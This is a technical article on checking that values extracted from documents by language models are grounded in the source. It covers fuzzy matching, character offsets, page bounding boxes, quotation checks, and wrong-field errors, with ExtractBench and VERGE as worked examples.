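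The standard treatment for ligatures is NFKD, a Unicode normalization form that replaces special characters with plainer equivalents. One token-matching method on Rust Digger, a catalogue of software packages, applies NFKD and lowercases the text before comparing characters. NFKD leaves curly quotation marks unchanged, so they need a separate rule. It also turns superscript footnote numbers into ordinary digits, so "£48,000²" becomes "£48,0002".

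OCR, the software that reads text from page images, can misread an 8 as a 3 and put the wrong digit in the text given to the model. A matcher that treats the two digits as alike would correctly ignore a difference caused by that error, but it would also accept a model's own mistake with the same digits. It is better to send a doubtful digit to a person, who can check the page image to see which error occurred, than to add a matching rule for it.

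Elisions are risky because the skipped words can reverse the meaning. LangExtract's coverage measures how much of the returned string occurs in the source, not what the string leaves out, so "does grant exclusivity" scores 3/3. The density rule gives little protection, since only one word is missing. Code in Hugging Face's *interface utils* goes further and accepts fragments of a quotation in a different order. A model could combine "The Supplier" and "shall pay an annual fee" from the services agreement into a sentence that makes the wrong company pay.

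Fuzzy matching also hides the changes that models make while copying. Semin and colleagues say these can include correcting factual errors, and they warn that fuzzy matching may itself introduce errors. A corrected spelling in a name is usually welcome, but if the model corrects a figure, the record no longer matches the document.

### Short strings match by chance

A short string can occur in a document for reasons unrelated to the field. The services agreement is only a few lines long, but it contains all ten digits. If the schema had a field for the number of renewals and the model invented any single-digit value, a verbatim containment check would accept it.

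Comparing whole tokens reduces false matches. The only one-digit tokens in the agreement are 1, 3 and 7, so most invented digits would fail to match. Of the 90 numbers from 10 to 99, seven occur as a string of characters, including the 25 inside "2025", but only four (10, 48, 60 and 90) occur as tokens. Comparing whole tokens also prevents "8,000" from matching inside "48,000", but "48" still matches there because the comma separates it from the zeros.

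An invented number is more likely to match the source text by chance in a longer document. A long contract might contain 45 different two-digit numbers, which is half of all two-digit numbers, so an invented one would match half the time. With 45 different six-digit numbers, an invented one would match only 1 time in 20,000. These figures assume that the model invents numbers at random, but in practice it will produce plausible ones more often. Contracts often contain notice periods of 30, 60 and 90 days, so a wrong notice period is especially likely to match something. LangExtract reduces the risk by splitting long documents into chunks and looking for each extraction only in the chunk it came from.

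Allowing inexact matches increases the number of chance matches. If a matcher allows one wrong digit in a seven-digit account number, each seven-digit number in the document matches itself and 63 others, since any of the seven digits can be replaced with any of nine alternatives.

A minimum length helps with partial matches. LeXtract requires at least two matching tokens, which would rule out partial matches on "£" or "the". This rule would still allow a partial match for "3 March 2026", whose first two tokens occur in the signing date. A minimum length also can't apply to whole values, because the correct notice period, 60, has only two characters.

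### Recorded errors

The changelog for the Elixir version of LangExtract (2026) describes several alignment errors found on test documents. One version gave every repeated mention in a chunk the position of the first, so the extracted text was right but the location of the later mentions was wrong. In a test of extracting names, 32% of the exact spans had a position already assigned to another extraction.

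Other errors made the aligner reject correct strings. An earlier tokenizer kept "Tooke's" as one token, so the name "Tooke" didn't match it. After the programmers changed the tokenizer to split words at apostrophes, names not found fell from 49 to 0 and fuzzy matches from 44 to 3. A broader revision of the aligner raised the share of exact matches on passages of dialogue from 77.5% to 93.7%, the same as Google's Python version.

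The output format and the prompt also affect matching. When the programmers switched the output format from YAML to JSON, fuzzy matches in the dialogue test fell from 68 to 17, and strings not found fell from two to none. Without an instruction to copy verbatim, the model produced dozens of strings that the aligner couldn't place, including content from the prompt's examples.

These figures count how often the aligner assigned each status, so they don't give a rate of false matches. An aligner that accepted everything would match every string, including the wrong ones. To measure false matches, a developer could take values that people have confirmed, change one digit or word in each, and count how many the aligner still accepts. Running the aligner on correct variants, such as "Limited" for "Ltd", would give the rate of false rejections.

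Semin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much failed matches can lower a model's score. On a grammar-correction task whose texts have unusual spacing, a 24-billion-parameter model scored 15.5 out of 100 when it wrote strings freely and a program searched for them, and 23.0 with LogitMatch, the researchers' copying constraint. On name recognition, however, the constraint lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 81.7 to 79.8. Failed matches were evidently a minor problem for that model on that task, so a fuzzy matcher would have had little to recover.

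### Rules for each type of field

The fee and the name need different rules because even a small change to a number makes it a different number, while a name can often change and still refer to the same company. The schema gives each field's type, so a program can choose the rule.

| Type of field | Differences to ignore | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | thousands separators, spaces, a missing currency symbol | every digit of the complete number, and the currency if the model gives one |
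| Identifier | spaces and hyphens that only group the characters | every letter and digit, in order |
| Date, as printed | case and spacing | the day, month and year |
| Name | case, spacing, style of quotation marks, abbreviations on a fixed list | every other word, and any number |
| Quoted clause | the same, plus line-end hyphens and a few missing or extra words | every number, and words such as "not", "unless" and "except" |

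Under these rules, "£43,000" fails because one digit differs, and 48000 passes because it differs from the source only in punctuation and the currency symbol. The value "48" fails because it isn't the complete number. "Northgate Laboratories Limited" passes if the list of abbreviations includes "Labs" and "Ltd".

A fixed list is safer than a similarity threshold even for names. "Northgate Labs 2 Ltd" would be a different company, perhaps a subsidiary, but its difflib ratio against the supplier's name is 36/38, or 0.95. The correct name written out in full scores only 0.75. A similarity score can still help find the closest name in the document to show a reviewer.

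When a value is normalized or derived, these rules apply to the source text that the model returns, such as "3 March 2025". The conversion needs a separate check.

For short values, the model can return a longer quotation along with the value. The program then checks that the document contains the quotation and that the quotation contains the value. A whole sentence is very unlikely to match by chance, even if the value is only two digits. But the sentence can contain more than one possible value. The amendment to the services agreement replaces "ninety (90)" with "sixty (60)", so a model that quotes the sentence exactly can return either number and pass both checks.

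## ExtractBench: character offsets and page boxes as required pointers

A program that searches for a returned value may find it in a passage the model never used. Requiring the system to return a pointer with every value avoids this, because a program or a reviewer can check the one place the pointer identifies. The program can also reject any value without a pointer. Null values don't need one because there is no text to point to, and a derived value, such as the monthly fee of 4000, must point to the text it was computed from.

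*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current systems point to the sources of the values they extract. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells document-processing software, and contains 370 business documents with 4,869 pages, including customs forms, fund holdings and bankruptcy filings. A system should return each value with its source page and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the relevant text. Contextual AI's unrelated benchmark of the same name, by Ferguson and colleagues, doesn't score pointers.

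### How a box earns credit

A field counts as grounded only if its value is correct and its box is on the right page and overlaps an accepted box closely enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. For a returned box A and an accepted box B,

IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B.

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. ExtractBench requires a score of at least 0.5. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that read both images and text, gives 0.5 as the common threshold.

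The threshold is strict in practice because the accepted boxes fit tightly around a word or a few words. Suppose the fee, "£48,000", fills a box 70 units wide and 14 high, inside a table cell that measures 200 by 30. A system that returns the outline of the cell has found the fee, but its IoU is 980/6,000, or 0.16, so it gets no credit. A box of the right size passes if it is shifted either horizontally by up to a third of its width or vertically by up to a third of its height, which is less than 5 units here.

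The accepted boxes come mainly from long synthetic lists and 169 scanned forms. For the lists, the team's code generates the PDF and reads each value's position from it. For the forms, an extraction system proposes a box for each field, and a person accepts, changes or removes it. If that system is also being tested, this procedure probably favours it, since people tend to accept a box that looks about right.

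When a value appears in several places, such as a drug name in both a title and a dosage table, a box around any of the listed places earns credit. This works for repeated facts but would not work for the notice period in the services agreement, because the value 60 depends on clause 7 and the amendment together. If the benchmark listed both places, a system could get full credit for pointing to only one.

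### The right page and the wrong words

Six of the 14 systems returned pointers. The table gives F1 scores in percent for four of them. The other two, cheaper versions of LlamaIndex's own product, LlamaExtract, scored 44.1 and 40.4 at the word level.

| System | Word level, all documents | Page level, all documents | Page level, up to 10 pages | Page level, 11–50 pages | Page level, over 50 pages |
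|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 46.4 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 87.1 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 43.3 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Extend Max Context | 25.1 | 48.9 | 61.7 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Datalab | 2.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 38.6 | 0.0 |

The best system scored 84.9 for finding the right page but only 46.4 for finding the right words. Page-level scores overstate how well a system locates values in short documents. The services agreement fits on one page, so "page 1" is correct for every field and doesn't help a reviewer find the value. The median length of the benchmark's dense forms and invoices is also one page.

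The word-level scores may be too harsh. A system that draws boxes around whole paragraphs or table rows would score reasonably well at the page level but fail almost every word-level test, and Datalab's scores fit this pattern. Its boxes may be too large to pass but still useful to a reviewer.

Document length affected the systems differently. Extend's and Datalab's grounding scores fell to zero on documents of more than 50 pages. Missing values explain part of this, since a value that isn't returned can't be grounded. But on tables of more than a thousand rows, Extend still scored 24.8% for its values and Datalab 32.7%, so they probably also lost pointers for values they did return. Agentic Plus scored higher at the word level on long documents (54.7) than on short ones (43.7), probably because the documents were of different kinds. None of the hand-checked forms is longer than 50 pages,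 so the boxes in long documents come from synthetic lists, which are mostly clean printed text.

LlamaIndex has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Introducing ExtractBench* presents Agentic Plus as a new product that launched alongside the benchmark and ranks first on it. The benchmark's tight word-level boxes also favor a product that offers them. But the data and scoring code are public, so competitors can rerun the tests. A company trying only to advertise its product would also be unlikely to choose a measure on which it scores 46.4.

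### Models that nobody asked for a box

The other eight systems scored zero at both levels. Six were vision-language models, which take page images and text as input, and two were coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The zeros show only that these systems don't return pointers by default, because in their published prompts Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues asked for JSON that fits the schema and didn't mention pages or boxes. When LlamaIndex later announced a public leaderboard, it said that reviewers of these systems' output "cannot see exactly where each value came from", but didn't mention that the systems hadn't been asked for a location.

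Other researchers did ask models to locate their answers, and the models had trouble. *ExStrucTiny* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) required the text, page and box for each value in 304 extraction tasks, and it lists locating answers among the remaining challenges for current models. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (2025) shows examples in which three prompting methods all put the box far from the answer, and only DocExplainer, the paper's own method, came close.

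Poor results can also come from reading a model's box coordinates under the wrong convention. Some models give a box's corners in thousandths of the image, some use pixels, and some give one corner with a width and height. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that using the wrong convention for one model would have lowered its mean IoU by 0.68, which would have looked like an inability to locate anything. Under the right conventions, the best model reached a mean IoU of 0.866, though this was on biology images, where the target is usually much larger than a word on a page. Two models mostly repeated the example box from the prompt, so a developer who includes an example should check for copies of it.

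### Checking character offsets

In plain text, the pointer can be a pair of character offsets, and the check takes one line of Python:

`source[start:end] == quote`

Python counts characters from zero and leaves out the character at the end position. If someone saves the services agreement as a text file with one line break between paragraphs, "ninety (90)" in clause 7 runs from position 291 to 302. The table shows what the program finds when something goes wrong.

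| Situation | Offsets | Text at those offsets |
|---|---|---|
| correct pointer | 291–302 | `ninety (90)` |
| end position meant to be included | 291–301 | `ninety (90` |
| bytes read as characters | 292–303 | `inety (90) ` |
| counted from the start of clause 7 | 55–66 | ` (the "Cust` |
| second PDF reader adds blank lines between paragraphs | 291–302 | `on ninety (` |
| new version prints "sixty (60)" in clause 7 | 291–302 | `sixty (60) ` |

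The check rejects all five faulty pointers because the system supplies both offsets and a quotation, and the text at the offsets has to match the quotation. Offsets alone would always return some text, but the program would have nothing to compare it with.

Models also miscount characters. Semin and colleagues explain that a model learns only indirectly how many characters each token contains, so the positions it writes are "informed guesses". These errors are irregular, and no correction to the program will fix them.

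The errors in the table have regular causes, and a developer can fix most of them. The byte error comes from the pound sign, which is one character but takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text files, so every later byte offset in the agreement is one higher than the character offset. Curly quotation marks take three bytes each, so the gap would widen quickly in a typeset contract that uses them. The mistake is easy to make because providers follow different conventions. One Google reference page, for example, defines its start index in bytes. A test document without accents or symbols won't reveal the problem, because its byte and character offsets are the same.

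Counting from the wrong starting point usually happens when a program splits a long document into chunks. Clause 7 starts at character 236, so if it begins a new chunk, the program has to add 236 to every offset in that chunk. Forgetting which chunk an offset came from can be worse than forgetting to add. If each paragraph is a chunk, "ninety (90)" starts 55 characters into both clause 7 and the amendment, so the pointer 55–66 passes the check in both.

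Character offsets are hard to use with PDFs because many PDFs store pieces of text with positions on the page instead of one continuous string. Two programs can extract the same words with different line breaks, or read two columns in a different order. A scan has no text until OCR software creates some. Offsets are therefore valid only for the extracted text they were computed from, and the system should keep that text. Page boxes stay valid whichever program extracts the text, provided the page itself doesn't change.

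If the parties issue a new version of the agreement, the old pointer should fail, which shows that the record needs to be checked again. Storing a checksum of the text with each pointer would distinguish a changed document from a model's mistake.

### Copying a quotation and computing the offsets

Since models copy better than they count, a system can ask for the quotation and leave the counting to a program. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, uses this method in a system that summarizes groups of news articles. The model breaks each article into short claims. For each claim, it copies a supporting quotation, and the prompt forbids it to give offsets. A program then does the following:

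1. It searches the article for the exact quotation.
2. If that fails, it ignores differences in case, spacing and punctuation and looks for the most similar passage, much as LangExtract does. The similarity must be at least 0.85.
3. It converts the match into a position in the original article, allowing for any split into chunks.
4. If it finds no match, it drops the claim.

On a sample of 1,000 article groups, the program matched 88% of the quotations exactly and 9% approximately, and dropped the other 3%. With Llama-3.1-70B, an older and weaker model, the share it could match fell to about 90%. Every surviving claim has a location in a real article, however badly the model performs. Guan points out that this guarantee takes very little to provide, so there is no reason to leave it out of a system.

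In 4% of cases, the program chose the wrong occurrence of a repeated string. This could happen in the services agreement, where "ninety (90)" appears in clause 7 (characters 291–302) and again in the amendment (372–383), where it identifies the text being replaced. If the model quotes the words from the amendment, a search that stops at the first match returns 291–302, and the reviewer sees clause 7 with its ninety days apparently in force. The offset check passes because the text at 291–302 is "ninety (90)".

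Longer quotations solve most cases where a quotation matches more than one place. The phrase "ninety (90) days" occurs only in clause 7, and "replace 'ninety (90)'" only in the amendment. The program can count the matches and, if there is more than one, ask the model for more of the surrounding text. This is more reliable than asking the model which occurrence it used, since that again requires counting. Longer quotations don't help with tables or forms in which whole lines are identical, where a row number or a box is a better pointer.

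Guan notes that a correct location doesn't show that the text there supports the claim. In a sample of 300 claims with genuine quotations, 90% followed from their quotations, rising to 94% after the system filtered out claims that a support judge rated poorly. In 12% of claims, the model filled in the wrong name, time or place when it rewrote the claim to make sense by itself. Field values carry a similar risk, because the field name supplies context that the quotation may lack.

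Short pointers make checking faster. Annotators needed 31 seconds per claim when a system cited whole passages, 14 seconds with a rival system that cited short spans, and 9 seconds with Guan's system. But they saw only the cited text and judged whether it supported the claim. That is the right way to test a citation, but it doesn't establish grounding, which depends on the whole document.

To avoid republishing news articles, Guan's public dataset gives positions for about 320,000 claims but leaves the quotations blank, and a script fills them in from the user's own copy of the articles. If that copy has even one extra character near the beginning, the later quotations will be shifted, and the user has no stored quotations to compare them with. A checksum for each quotation would reveal the shift without republishing the text.

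### Citation features from model providers

Some providers now return pointers themselves, but developers need to check what the pointers refer to. Google Cloud's *Interface GroundingSupportSegment (1.10.0)* describes a segment whose start and end positions, in bytes, refer to the model's response, not to the source. Using those positions for the offset check on the contract would therefore compare the wrong text. A separate list links each segment to retrieved material, and Google Cloud says it fills this list when the material comes from Google Search or its Agent Platform Search. A developer who pastes a contract into the prompt apparently can't rely on getting these links.

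Pointers into the developer's own documents are more useful for extraction. Strands Agents' *strands.types.citations*, which follows Amazon's Bedrock interface, defines a location by document number, start character and end character. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a similar feature for its Claude models, with a different pointer for each type of input:

| Input | Pointer | Counting starts at |
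|---|---|---|
| plain text | range of characters | 0 |
| PDF with a text layer | range of pages | 1 |
| blocks supplied by the developer | range of blocks | 0 |

A citation's range always excludes its end position, even for pages. A citation of page 5 therefore starts at 5 and ends at 6, and a program that includes the end will highlight one page too many. The feature can't cite scans without extractable text, so it wouldn't help with many of the forms in ExtractBench.

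With this feature, the model writes its citations in a standard format, and Anthropic's software converts them into positions and cited text. The developer doesn't have to search for a quotation or work out which of several identical strings was meant. In plain text, the smallest unit the model can cite is normally a sentence. For a PDF, the position is only a page range, but the developer can search those pages for the cited text. Developers who want finer pointers can divide the document into their own blocks, such as one for each table row.

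Anthropic warns that the feature may return few citations or none if the prompt demands only JSON. It recommends asking for one cited line per field, such as `notice_days: 60`, and converting the lines into a record afterwards. A line can have several citations, so the model can cite both clause 7 and the amendment for the notice period. The developer's code then has to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. The code also has to accept a correct null without a citation.

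## VERGE: real quotations attached to the wrong field

A model can return a genuine quotation, with a correct pointer, for a value that the quotation doesn't support. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about plants and animals. A program searched the source texts for 5.2 million of the system's quotations and found 93.5% of them word for word, but this doesn't show how many support their values.

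*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests the two things separately. The system checks clinical notes on adults under 50, most of whom are too young for routine colorectal cancer screening, for six symptoms (abdominal pain, rectal bleeding, rectal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss) and a family history of the disease. A clinician labelled 578 notes from a Dallas health system, which gave 4,033 note-finding pairs, 702 of them positive. For each pair, VERGE answers yes or no, and it must support each yes with evidence from the note.

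### Two checks and a correction loop

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, makes all the judgments. It first reads the note and, for each finding, returns an answer, a quotation, the section of the note it came from, and the person it concerns. VERGE then follows these steps.

1. **Text check.** A program compares the quotation with the note, using measures that range from an exact search to similarity of meaning. It grades the match as strong, moderate, weak or none.
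2. **Validity check.** The model acts as a support judge and reads the whole note. It decides whether the quotation affirms the finding, concerns the patient and the right time, and directly supports this particular finding. For family history, the note must also name a blood relative and the right type of cancer.
3. **Search behind a no.** If the answer is no, the system searches the note for the finding's name and synonyms and checks whether any mention affirms that the patient has it now.
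4. **Correction.** If a check fails, the model gets a list of the problems and reads the note again. It can change a no to yes only with a quotation that occurs in the note, apart from small differences in formatting.
5. **Repetition.** The checks and corrections can run for up to five rounds. Claims that are still unsettled go to a person.

A yes passes only if the text match is strong or moderate and the validity check succeeds.

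In one note, the model answered "yes" for abdominal pain and cited a passage about bright red blood from the rectum, which had started recently after a hard bowel movement. The model copied the passage correctly from the note, so it would pass a text check. But the passage describes rectal bleeding, which a patient can have without abdominal pain. The validity check rejected the quotation, and the correction step changed the answer to "no", which matched the clinician's label. The same quotation would have been good evidence for the rectal bleeding field.

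### What the verifier flagged

The checks passed 3,666 claims and sent the other 367 for correction. The table shows the problems they recorded. A claim can have more than one problem, so the counts add up to more than 367.

| Problem | Claims | Share of the 367 |
|---|---|---|
| the evidence fails the validity check | 222 | 60.5% |
| the answer is no, but the note seems to affirm the finding | 189 | 51.5% |
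| the quotation matches the note only weakly | 46 | 12.5% |
| there is no usable quotation | 13 | 3.5% |
| the quotation isn't in the note | 8 | 2.2% |

Hooman and colleagues conclude that citing real text for the wrong claim is more common than making text up, and that text matching alone would catch only a minority of the errors that matter. This is probably right, but the counts are weaker evidence than they look because they are totals of the verifier's own flags. The same small model made and judged the claims, and no person checked the flags one by one.

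Of the 367 flagged claims, 226 left the loop with their answer unchanged. In some of these, the answer was presumably right and only the quotation was bad, so the flag was justified. In others, the flag may have been a false alarm, or a wrong answer may have survived. The published results don't separate these cases. The study is also unclear about when a claim can leave the loop. According to one passage, every correction goes back to the verifier. According to another, a claim leaves as soon as the correction step repeats the same answer, which would let the model override an objection by repeating itself.

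Even so, the text checks raised at most 67 flags. Validity failures would still outnumber them unless about 70% of the validity flags were false alarms. That rate would be high, but with 226 unchanged answers it isn't impossible.

The 222 validity failures include more than wrong-field evidence, because a quotation also fails this check if it denies the finding, describes an old problem or concerns a relative. Hooman and colleagues report ten failures specific to family history but don't break down the rest, so readers can't tell how many resembled the rectal bleeding case.

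### Did the corrections help?

The clinician's labels give a better test, because they don't depend on the flags. Precision, the share of yes answers that were right, rose from 0.764 before the checks to 0.849 after them. Recall, the share of the clinician's positive findings that the system found, barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.702. False positives fell from about 153 to about 88, while true positives fell by about two. When the researchers resampled the patients, the 95% interval for the gain in precision ran from 0.057 to 0.112, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger model from another family, Ministral 3 14B, gave a similar final result.

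The system changed 133 answers, of which 98 became right and 35 became wrong. Only 80 claims settled on a new answer within five rounds, so many of the other changes probably came from the 59 claims that kept switching between yes and no. VERGE scores those claims on the answer they hold after the last round. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from answers that the system had passed to a person.

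The changes also differed greatly between findings.

| Finding | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rectal pain | 43 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| abdominal pain | 21 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| rectal bleeding | 20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| family history | 7 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| constipation | 4 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| diarrhoea | 2 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
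| weight loss | 1 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Most of the benefit came from the two pain fields and the bleeding field, which are easy to confuse because each shares a symptom or a body part with another field. This would be expected if wrong-field evidence was a large part of the problem. For constipation, diarrhoea and weight loss, the loop did slightly more harm than good. A developer could reasonably run the check only on fields that closely resemble another field in the schema.

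Hooman and colleagues don't report an experiment with the validity check switched off, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the check. The labels also come from a single clinician, and only 18 of the family-history labels are positive.

Other studies support the general point without relying on a model's flags. In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on receipts, forms, invoices and contracts, and counted how many extracted values appeared in the page's text. Models with similar shares of values on the page differed widely in accuracy. *VERDICT* (2026), which extracts data about molecules from scientific articles, reports that 231 of 235 extracted numbers (98.3%) were traceable to the articles. But 15 of the 231 were in the wrong field of the record, so at most 216 of the 235 (92%) were right.

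### Quotations that support only part of a claim

A bad quotation doesn't show that the value is wrong. Hooman and colleagues found cases where the verifier correctly rejected a quotation, but the correction step then answered "no" without looking for better evidence elsewhere in the note.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University measured how often models attach weak quotations to claims that better quotations could support. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic clinical questions and the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section. A support judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotations supported all, some or none of the points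 in each claim. On a sample of 70 claims, its verdicts matched one human annotator's 91% of the time and another's 89% of the time.

The table shows five of the models, and each figure is a share of all the claims that model made. The last column also counts claims for which a later search of the same guideline sections found the missing support.

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
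|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for almost every claim, but the quotations supported the whole claim only 37.1% of the time. Of its 645 claims with a quotation, 399 had partial support, two had no support, and no quotation contradicted its claim. One partly supported claim recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week.

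The missing detail was usually in the guidelines. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek search for text supporting the 345 Opus claims that went beyond their quotations in this way. It found some for 316, which raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Much of the gap therefore came from incomplete quotations rather than false claims. The 85.1% may be somewhat generous, because a program checked only that the new quotations were verbatim, and DeepSeek itself judged whether they supported the claims.

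The instructions also encouraged thin quotations by asking for a "SHORT" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, the figure for Opus rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Two repeat runs with the original wording scored about 43%, so part of the increase may be chance. But full support rose for every model, by 11 percentage points on average among claims with a quotation, so the request is worth including in the prompt.

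The audit covers claims in prose, so its percentages don't carry over to the fields of a record. Fields would probably do better, because a field usually asserts less than a sentence of medical advice, and shorter claims were better supported in the audit. Opus fully supported 59% of its quoted claims that had fewer than 25 words and 28% of those that had 35 or more.

A real quotation can still support only part of an extracted field. The record `"annual_fee": 48000` means that the amount is 48,000, that it is a fee, and that it covers a year. The quotation "an annual fee of £48,000" supports all three, but "£48,000" supports only the amount. A checker that sees only "£48,000" can't tell an annual fee from a deposit or a cap on liability.

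### How values end up in the wrong field

**Swapped roles.** The simplest case is a record that swaps the parties, giving Orrin Foods plc as the supplier and Northgate Labs Ltd as the customer. Das, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Error Analysis for Document-level Information Extraction*, give the example of a system that recorded the perpetrator of a terrorist attack as its victim. Amounts have roles too, and Ji and colleagues show a model reporting a net total as the gross amount. Das and colleagues found few role errors in the systems of 1992 or in more recent ones, all of which mostly failed by missing information. But current models are better at finding values, which gives them more chances to misplace one.

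A value can be attached to the wrong field when it comes from the neighbouring row or column. *OCR or Not?* (2026) describes an invoice from which OCR software extracted the item number and the quantity side by side, so a model could confuse them. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) found labels paired with the wrong values on forms. Turning a page into a single stream of text removes the positions that show which label goes with which value.

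Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often models misread a table while answering questions about it. They counted both omitted rows and wrong citations, such as a value from the wrong column. The share of responses with such errors ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. These are small or older models, and many of the responses with errors still reached the right answer. Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything reduced its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

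The mistake can also happen before the extraction model receives the document. If the software that converts a page to text puts a value under the wrong header, the model can read the text correctly and still assign the value to the wrong field. The quotation will match the converted text, so only a check against the page image can catch the error. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such software, treats swapped column headers as a critical error.

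**The wrong date.** A contract may have separate dates for signing, commencement, amendment and expiry. In the services agreement, for example, a model could wrongly give 10 January 2026 as the effective date. Financial reports have the same problem with periods, because a table often prints this year's revenue next to last year's. But in *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, gpt-oss-20b got 97.3% of date fields right. The study describes these fields as structured and constrained by a protocol, which probably made them easier.

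A model can confuse the people named in a letter. For example, it can record a patient's mother's cancer as the patient's own, or the referring doctor as the surgeon. VERGE therefore calls for the person to be identified with each finding.

When a document describes several invoices or patients, a value can land in the right field of the wrong record. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated this error in *Right Values, Wrong Places* by giving models a complete list of records and asking them only to arrange it in a hierarchy. On one set of tasks, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. The 31B version put 99.9% in the right place on those tasks but solved only half of the tasks with another structure. Because the study tested reorganizing data rather than extracting it, it doesn't show how often extraction systems make this mistake.

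### Quoting the label with the value

The cheapest remedy is to require a quotation that contains whatever links the value to its field.

| Error | Example | What the quotation should include |
|---|---|---|
| swapped roles | Orrin Foods plc as supplier | the name and the defined term that follows it |
| neighbouring cell | a quantity given as an item number | the cell, its row label and its column header |
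| wrong date | 10 January 2026 as effective date | the date and a word such as "sign" or "effective" |
| wrong person | a mother's cancer given as the patient's | the words that identify who has the disease |
| wrong record | a total from another invoice | the total and the invoice number |

A program can then test for the label. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives an illustrative scoring rule for the total in a claim document. An amount scores 0.30 if it appears in the document and another 0.40 if it appears immediately after "Total Due:". A valid format and a plausible size add 0.15 each. An amount that appears only elsewhere in the document scores at most 0.60, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject it.

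A name can appear close to a label and still belong to a different field. The services agreement begins `Northgate Labs Ltd (the "Supplier") and Orrin Foods plc (the "Customer")`. Only one word separates "Supplier" from "Ltd" before it and from "Orrin" after it, so a rule that accepts any name near "Supplier" would accept both companies. The program needs a rule that in contracts the defined term follows the name.

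*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes an error that a text check missed and a label rule caught. The system extracts settings from satellite test records, including the abort limit, the level at which the test should stop. The text check requires every quotation to appear in the records and to agree with the value in numbers and units. A wrong limit of 65 g passed this check because the quoted sentence does state 65 g. The label rule removed the value because it requires any quotation for the abort limit to include wording about aborting.

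The system sets values that fail the check to null, so it also loses some correct ones. Keyword rules cause this loss when a document uses an unexpected phrase. A rule that requires "sign" or "effective" would reject the date in a contract that begins "with effect from 3 March 2025", unless it also accepts "effect". It is therefore better to send a value that fails the label check to a reviewer than to delete it.

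Labels can also come from the model itself, which makes them less reliable. In *FinVerify* (2026), a system that verifies financial calculations, a model records a quotation for each number along with its period, unit, scale and company. A program confirms that the quotation is in the evidence and contains the number. This check doesn't guarantee that the period is right, so last year's revenue could pass as this year's. A stricter version would require the model to also quote the column header and have the program check it for the year.

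### Questions about roles

When no fixed wording marks the role, a support judge has to read the passage. A general question such as "Does this quotation support the value?" makes it easy to approve any relevant quotation. Specific questions such as "Which company provides the service?", "Which company pays?" or "Whose cancer does this sentence describe?" are harder to get wrong. The judge should answer before it sees the extracted value. Yang and colleagues found that even Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much stronger model than the ones it was checking, could be swayed by a response and overlook its errors. They had to give it the correct final answers to make it reliable.

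A checker can also reverse the question. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that reads each document twice. One prompt names a field and requests its value. The other has the model scan the document and list the most prominent values for each field. If the two readings disagree, the field is probably ambiguous. If only the prompt that names the field returns a value, the model may have supplied one just because the prompt requested it, so the value deserves less confidence. For the services agreement, a reverse question would be "What is Orrin Foods plc in this contract?" The answer might reveal that the model had swapped the parties, though the same model may well misread the sentence the same way both times.

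None of these questions settles whether the passage denies the fact or is out of date. That takes separate rules for negation and amendments.

### Constraints between fields

A program can also compare fields with each other without using a model, as in the arithmetic check on the monthly and annual fees. For the services agreement, it could require that the supplier and the customer be different companies and that the effective date come before any amendment. The last rule would reject 10 January 2026 as the effective date if the schema also has a field for the amendment date.

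A constraint catches a swap only if it treats the two fields differently. "The supplier and the customer must differ" is still true after a swap, but "The net total can't exceed the gross total" becomes false unless there is no tax. A rule that the customer must be the one that pays would treat the two companies differently, but it can't catch a misreading of the agreement's opening line. The agreement names each company only in that line and afterwards calls them the Supplier and the Customer, so a model that misreads it will also name the wrong company as the payer, and the record will be consistent. An invoice is often easier to check, since the seller's name may appear again beside the bank details.

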